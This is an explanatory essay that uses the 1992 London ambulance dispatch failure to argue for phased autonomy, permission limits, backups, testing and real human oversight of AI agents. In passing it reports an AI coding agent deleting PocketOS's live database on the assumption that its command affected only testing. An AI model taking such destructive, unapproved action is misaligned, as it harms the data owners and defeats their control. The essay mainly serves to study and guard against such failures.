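Without a general failure rate for AI agents, a company has to decide how much an agent may do at first and what evidence would justify letting it do more. The investigators of London's 1992 dispatch failure faced a similar decision about the ambulance service's next computer system. They still wanted the service to have one, and their report includes a plan for introducing it in steps. They offered the plan as suggestions because they thought managers, staff and unions should settle the details together.

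### Three phases over four years

The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry expected a complete system to take up to four years. It recommended starting each phase only after managers and staff had gained confidence in the previous one, with the most useful steps first where possible.

Phase 1 would bring back the computerised call taking and the gazetteer, which staff had liked. The investigators thought the service could have the existing software working in two or three months if it passed a strict quality review. The computer would print each call for an allocator, who would choose an ambulance in the usual way. The investigators admitted that printers were "slightly primitive", but paper fitted the existing way of working and gave staff confidence. They wanted faster, sturdier printers, and safeguards to make sure every call printed and someone acted on it.

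In phase 2, allocators would get reliable information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. They would have one screen for incidents and another with a map of the fleet. The map would replace the old activation box only after it had proved reliable, and until then radio operators could update the records by hand as they spoke to crews. Orders would at first go out by voice on an open channel, so that a nearer crew about to become free could hear them and correct a choice that had looked right on the screen.

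In phase 3, the computer would send orders to the ambulances as data and begin to propose vehicles, but only as suggestions to allocators. Call takers could send a vehicle themselves only when there was "total confidence" in the proposals and the vehicle was within a sensible limit, such as 10 minutes from the incident.

London had already gone through similar stages in 1992, with a limit of 11 minutes. The important change was that the service could not start a phase until the previous one worked, whereas in 1992 it had moved on while earlier parts were still failing.

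The investigators wanted three features introduced last: dispatch by call takers, the London-wide pool of vehicles, and full automation of fleet management. They thought call takers could safely send vehicles only if every part of the system was "virtually 100% reliable", because the harm from bad choices would probably outweigh the benefit of the time saved.

That standard is very strict, but it was reasonable for the London system. Suppose skipping the allocator saves 30 seconds on each call, and a wrong choice delays an ambulance by six minutes. The shortcut would save time on average if it caused a wrong choice in fewer than one call in 12, or about 8%. But one patient who waits six extra minutes may suffer much more than 12 patients who each wait 30 seconds, and in London one error made others more likely. The standard would be too strict for work in which errors are small and don't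 lead to others.

"Total confidence" is a weaker condition, because people can be confident in a system that is wrong. A better condition would have been a test result, such as the share of ambulances whose status on the screen matched what the crew reported by radio. Phase 2 could have produced that figure every day, since radio operators would be talking to the crews anyway.

### The same steps for an agent

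Each step in the London plan has a close equivalent for an AI agent:

| Step in the London plan | What people still do | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: the computer records and prints calls | Allocators choose and send every ambulance | The agent takes notes or drafts, and a person does the rest |
| Phase 2: the computer shows where ambulances are | Allocators choose from better information | The agent can read live systems but not change them |
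| Phase 3, at first: the computer suggests a vehicle | Allocators accept or reject the suggestion | Suggestion-only mode |
| Phase 3, later: call takers may send a vehicle within 10 minutes of the incident | Call takers accept the proposal, and allocators handle the rest | The agent acts alone within fixed limits and asks about everything else |

The last row is not an exact match, because even at the end of the London plan a call taker had to accept each proposal, whereas an agent acting within its limits may not need anyone's approval. Companies that let agents act alone are giving software more autonomy than the investigators were willing to allow after four years of preparation.

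Suggestion-only mode has the best evidence, because researchers have tested it in real dispatch centres. The Swedish trial found a modest benefit, but the Copenhagen trial found no clear benefit. Neither trial tested what happens if the software later acts alone.

Fixed limits need more care with an agent than with a call taker because an agent can work much faster. An online shop might let an agent pay refunds of up to £30 without asking. The limit keeps any single mistake small, but an agent that misreads the refund policy could pay 1,000 wrong refunds in an hour and lose the shop £30,000. The shop also needs a limit on the total, such as £500 a day, after which the agent must stop until someone checks its work.

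### Backup, review and control of changes

The investigators also recommended safeguards that apply at every phase. The table includes two further protections for agents, limited permissions and reversible actions, which serve some of the same purposes as the 10-minute limit and the allocator's power to override did in London.

| Safeguard | Counterpart for an agent | Who uses it | Evidence that it works |
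|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what call takers may send | Permissions that cover only the task | Replit, which now separates development and live databases | An agent cannot delete what it cannot reach, but there are no published failure rates from before and after |
| Allocators who can override the computer | Actions that someone can undo | Railway, which delays deletions by 48 hours | It gives owners time to notice a mistake, but no figures show how often they do |
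| Fully tested backup | Copies of data that the agent cannot delete, and staff who can do its work by hand | Railway and London's ambulance service | Railway recovered PocketOS's data. London's paper system coped with an ordinary morning but not with New Year |
| Quality assurance with power to delay | A tester who can stop the rollout | London's control room staff, who delayed the 1996 launch | That launch went well, but it is only one case |
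| Independent review | Tests by people outside the supplier and the project | Epoch AI, which tests models on its own work | Its tests separated two models that roughly tied on its general index |
| Control of changes | A second check on every change, and new tests when the agent changes | Amazon, which requires peer review for access to live systems | No published comparison |

Most of this evidence comes from single cases. The argument for limited permissions is the strongest, because they work even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. However, an agent with very narrow permissions may be unable to finish useful work, and staff may respond by giving it a more powerful access token.

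London's later experience is the most informative about backup. After the New Year failure of 2017, reviewers recommended that ambulance crews, as well as control room staff, get regular refresher training in working on paper, because control room staff without a computer depend on what crews tell them. The London Ambulance Service report also recommends that managers on duty check the paper forms as staff fill them in. Managers first tried this during a planned shutdown in February 2017.

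The service planned an average of at least two and a half maintenance shutdowns a year, enough for each of its five shifts to experience one every two years. It had been aiming for five a year, which the technical review called generally unsustainable. Two years is a long gap, given that London's staff in 1992 had lost some of their skills after less than one year without practice. A company that gives a whole job to an agent must also deal with staff turnover. If a quarter of a team leaves each year, about 44% of the team will be new after two years, and none of them will have done the job by hand unless the company arranges practice.

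During the failed software upgrade of April 2017, later safeguards prevented harm after the first one failed. A review later found that nobody had adequately tested the changes beforehand, which left a conflict with London's version of the software undetected. Tests during the installation caught the problem, and staff kept working on paper while the service went back to the previous version.

Changes are harder to control with agents than they were in 1992. In March of that year, a reviewer recommended that the systems team control the log of changes, and that control room staff stop agreeing piecemeal changes with the software company. Those changes required a programmer, whereas anyone who can type can change an agent's instructions. The model's supplier may also update the model.

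Automated tests can make this easier to manage. Red teams deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes a tool called RAMPART that turns their findings into tests developers can repeat as the system changes. Such tests are good at catching known faults that return, but they may miss a new kind of fault that the latest change introduced.

The investigators thought control staff and crews should have trained together on at least part of the system, so that each understood the other's work and its stresses. For an agent, the equivalent is to train the people who approve its actions alongside those who keep the records it uses. This might have helped at Amazon, where an AI tool gave engineers advice from an outdated wiki. If the people responsible for the wiki pages had known the tool was using them, they would have had more reason to correct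 them. None of the companies in the incident reports describes joint training, so its value for agents is a guess.

### A route to the Board

In 1992, managers responsible for the project had not passed warnings on. The investigators therefore recommended that the project manager report to a new subcommittee of the ambulance service's Board, with members from all sides of the service. They also wanted an IT director with direct access to the Board, and suggested that outsiders such as the Metropolitan Police might advise the subcommittee. The project manager and the IT director would each have a route to the Board, so one executive could not easily keep bad news from it.

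This protection can weaken over time. By 2017, separate parts of the organisation shared responsibility for the dispatch system, and the Board again saw too little of it. After that year's failure, the service appointed a chief information officer and added a Board member with long IT experience, much the same remedy the Board had needed 24 years earlier.

A company introducing an agent needs someone who can pause it without permission from the project's promoters, and that person must be able to use this power in practice. A formal right to object would have done little for London's ambulance staff in 1992, because they feared for their jobs.

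An independent review gives the Board information that the project's managers have not selected. The investigators thought a review in 1992 would not have produced a working system any sooner, but should have found many of the problems before patients depended on it.

### How many clean cases are enough

The rule behind the estimate for New Orleans's crash calls also shows how much testing positive assurance takes. It comes from finding the failure rate *p* at which an agent would have only a 5% chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure:

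(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 cases without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

At its early 1993 rate, London would take about three weeks to receive 30,000 emergency calls. Even then, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean roughly one failure a week, which might be acceptable for refunds but is a poor standard for cardiac arrests.

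The rule assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the company needs about 60,000 cases with no failure found. This matters most for mistakes that leave little trace, such as when an AI confuses two crashes and the caller hangs up.

It also assumes that the cases are independent, which can be badly misleading. In London in 1992, a memory leak meant that every successful dispatch brought the server closer to crashing. Just before the crash, someone who counted each of the roughly 29,000 journeys since the error was introduced as a separate test could have put the chance of a crash below about 1 in 9,700 per journey.

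Changes to the software weaken the evidence too. Results from the old version are still some evidence if the change is small and well understood, but with an AI model it can be hard to know which behaviour has changed, so a cautious company would restart its count of tasks and failures after each update. If its agent does 2,000 tasks a month and the supplier updates the model every month, the company can never use its own records to show a failure rate below about 1 in 670. It would have to keep each version for longer, run many more tests before each update, or limit the harm a failure can do.

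Changed conditions have a similar effect. If a system failed on one call in 100,000 on ordinary nights and one in 100 when overloaded, it would have about a 74% chance of handling 30,000 ordinary calls without a failure. If 2,500 calls overloaded it on New Year's night, it would fail on about 25 of them. The 30,000 calls would be good evidence about ordinary nights, but the service would also need to test the system under a full load.

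Agents have an advantage in testing, because a company can run thousands of simulated tasks in a day without putting anyone at risk. But 30,000 slight variations on the same 50 tasks are much weaker evidence than 30,000 different tasks, and simulated tasks tend to be tidier than real work.

### Emergency dispatch under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, classifies AI for emergency dispatch as high-risk. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024), from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), quotes the definition, which covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or set priorities for dispatching them.

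Several of the duties resemble the London recommendations. They include managing risks, using suitable data, keeping records, ensuring human oversight, and monitoring the system in use. Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. EENA called the obligations "relatively light" because many of the processes already exist or make sense anyway, but it expected some services to need significant work on monitoring, testing and documentation.

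These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) by the British law firm Lewis Silkin. One reason was that the technical standards suppliers would use to comply were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

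The amended text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), applies the high-risk rules to systems already in use on 2 December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public ambulance service that starts using an AI tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the rules apply, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This spares services a rushed replacement, but it also gives them a reason to delay redesigning a tool that needs it.

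Software can be in the high-risk category even when a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance lists as high-risk a tool that listens to a call and helps the call taker judge how serious it is, and one that finds life-threatening calls in a queue and alerts staff. Alerts like Copenhagen's and advice like Sweden's on which patient should get an ambulance would probably count, as would Seattle's prompts if the city were in the EU.

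Plain transcription is outside the category, even if the software picks out keywords, because it does not evaluate or classify the call. However, a transcription tool that drops the word "not" from "he's not breathing" could mislead a call taker as badly as a wrong score. AI that manages emergency call traffic is also outside the category, although the BT and Optus failures show how much harm a network fault can do.

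The Act probably does not provide the independent review that the London investigators wanted. The amendment lists the types of system that outside assessors can apply to certify. The list covers regulated products and biometric systems, such as facial recognition, but not emergency dispatch, so suppliers of dispatch software will probably assess their own products. London's project team had also relied on its software company to check the company's own work.

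The Act's categories depend on what a system is for. A coding agent working on a car rental company's database would probably not count as high-risk, even if it could delete the whole database. The law is therefore likely to protect dispatch centres more than companies like PocketOS.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026 and called it the first in the world to give businesses comprehensive guidance on using them, according to the digital ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

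The framework from IMDA, a Singapore regulator, covers agents in any line of business, so it would apply to an incident like the one at PocketOS. It recommends assessing and limiting an agent's risks before using it. IMDA also warns that responsibility can become unclear among several organisations, and recommends defining who is responsible for what, both inside the company and with its suppliers. This is sensible advice, because the PocketOS deletion involved a coding tool, an AI model, a hosting company and the customer's own stored token.

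The regulator revised the framework in May 2026. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the new version takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies and adds case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the case studies show how organisations have put the framework into practice. These are useful examples, but companies that volunteer for a government case study are unlikely to be typical, and examples of adoption do not show whether the framework reduced failures.

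### When approval becomes a formality

Both the European and the Singaporean rules include human approval, but it protects nobody if the person approves everything. Suppose an employee reviews 200 requests a day from an agent, and one in 500 is harmful. An employee who clicks "approve" every time will be right 99.8% of the time and will finish early. A harmful request will arrive about every two and a half days and look much like the others.

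IMDA treats this as a problem of automation bias. It recommends requiring approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether human oversight still works.

Asking people for approval less often should help them pay attention to each request. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% seemed irreversible. If that share held at a company whose agent took 1,000 actions a day, someone would have about eight requests to review instead of 1,000, and could spend several minutes on each. But the company would first have to identify which actions are irreversible. By its own account, the PocketOS agent assumed that its command would affect only the testing environment, so it might not have asked for approval. The system that carries out the command has better information about what will be deleted, so it is safer to have that system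 require approval.

An audit also needs more than the approval rate, because a careful reviewer of a good agent and a careless reviewer of any agent will both approve nearly everything. The company can plant harmless test requests that a careful person should reject. If a reviewer rejects only eight of 20, approval is a weak safeguard, and the company can change the review screen, the workload or the agent's permissions. These tests take little effort, but reviewers who know about them may pay more attention than usual for a while.

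### The cost of waiting

Every phase, test and review takes time, and people who depend on a poor system suffer while they wait. Everyone who spoke to the London investigators agreed that the paper system was inefficient and that the service should replace it as soon as possible.

The right amount of testing depends on how much harm the delay causes. Dispatch software might, for example, prevent ten serious injuries or deaths a year but risk a failure that causes 40. A six-month test that cuts the chance of that failure from 30% to 10% would prevent eight injuries or deaths on average, while the delay would allow five that the software would have prevented, so the test is worth running. A second six-month test that cuts the chance from 10% to 5% would prevent only two and allow another five, so it is not worth running.

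Introducing the software in phases changes this calculation. If the safest part provides six of the ten units of benefit and is already in use, testing the rest for another six months forgoes only two, and the second test breaks even. This is a good reason to introduce the most useful steps first, as the investigators recommended, provided those steps are also fairly safe, as call taking was in London.

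London's recovery was much slower than planned. The investigators had hoped to restore computerised call taking within two or three months, but the service did not have a lasting system of this kind until January 1996, nearly three years after their report. The delay avoided another collapse, but it also put patients at risk, and nobody can say how many it harmed.

An organization can improve its service while it waits for new software. Hansard (1994) records that the government's extra £14.8 million would pay for 120 new emergency vehicles and 240 more staff, and ambulance response times improved before the new computer arrived. A company can similarly hire people or correct its records while it tests an agent, and accurate records will be useful whether or not the agent passes.

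Moving quickly is therefore most justified where the present service is bad and hard to improve in other ways. A 911 centre that cannot hire enough call takers has a better reason to accept an imperfect AI tool than a shop whose staff already answer customers within a day, although the centre must also guard against much worse mistakes.
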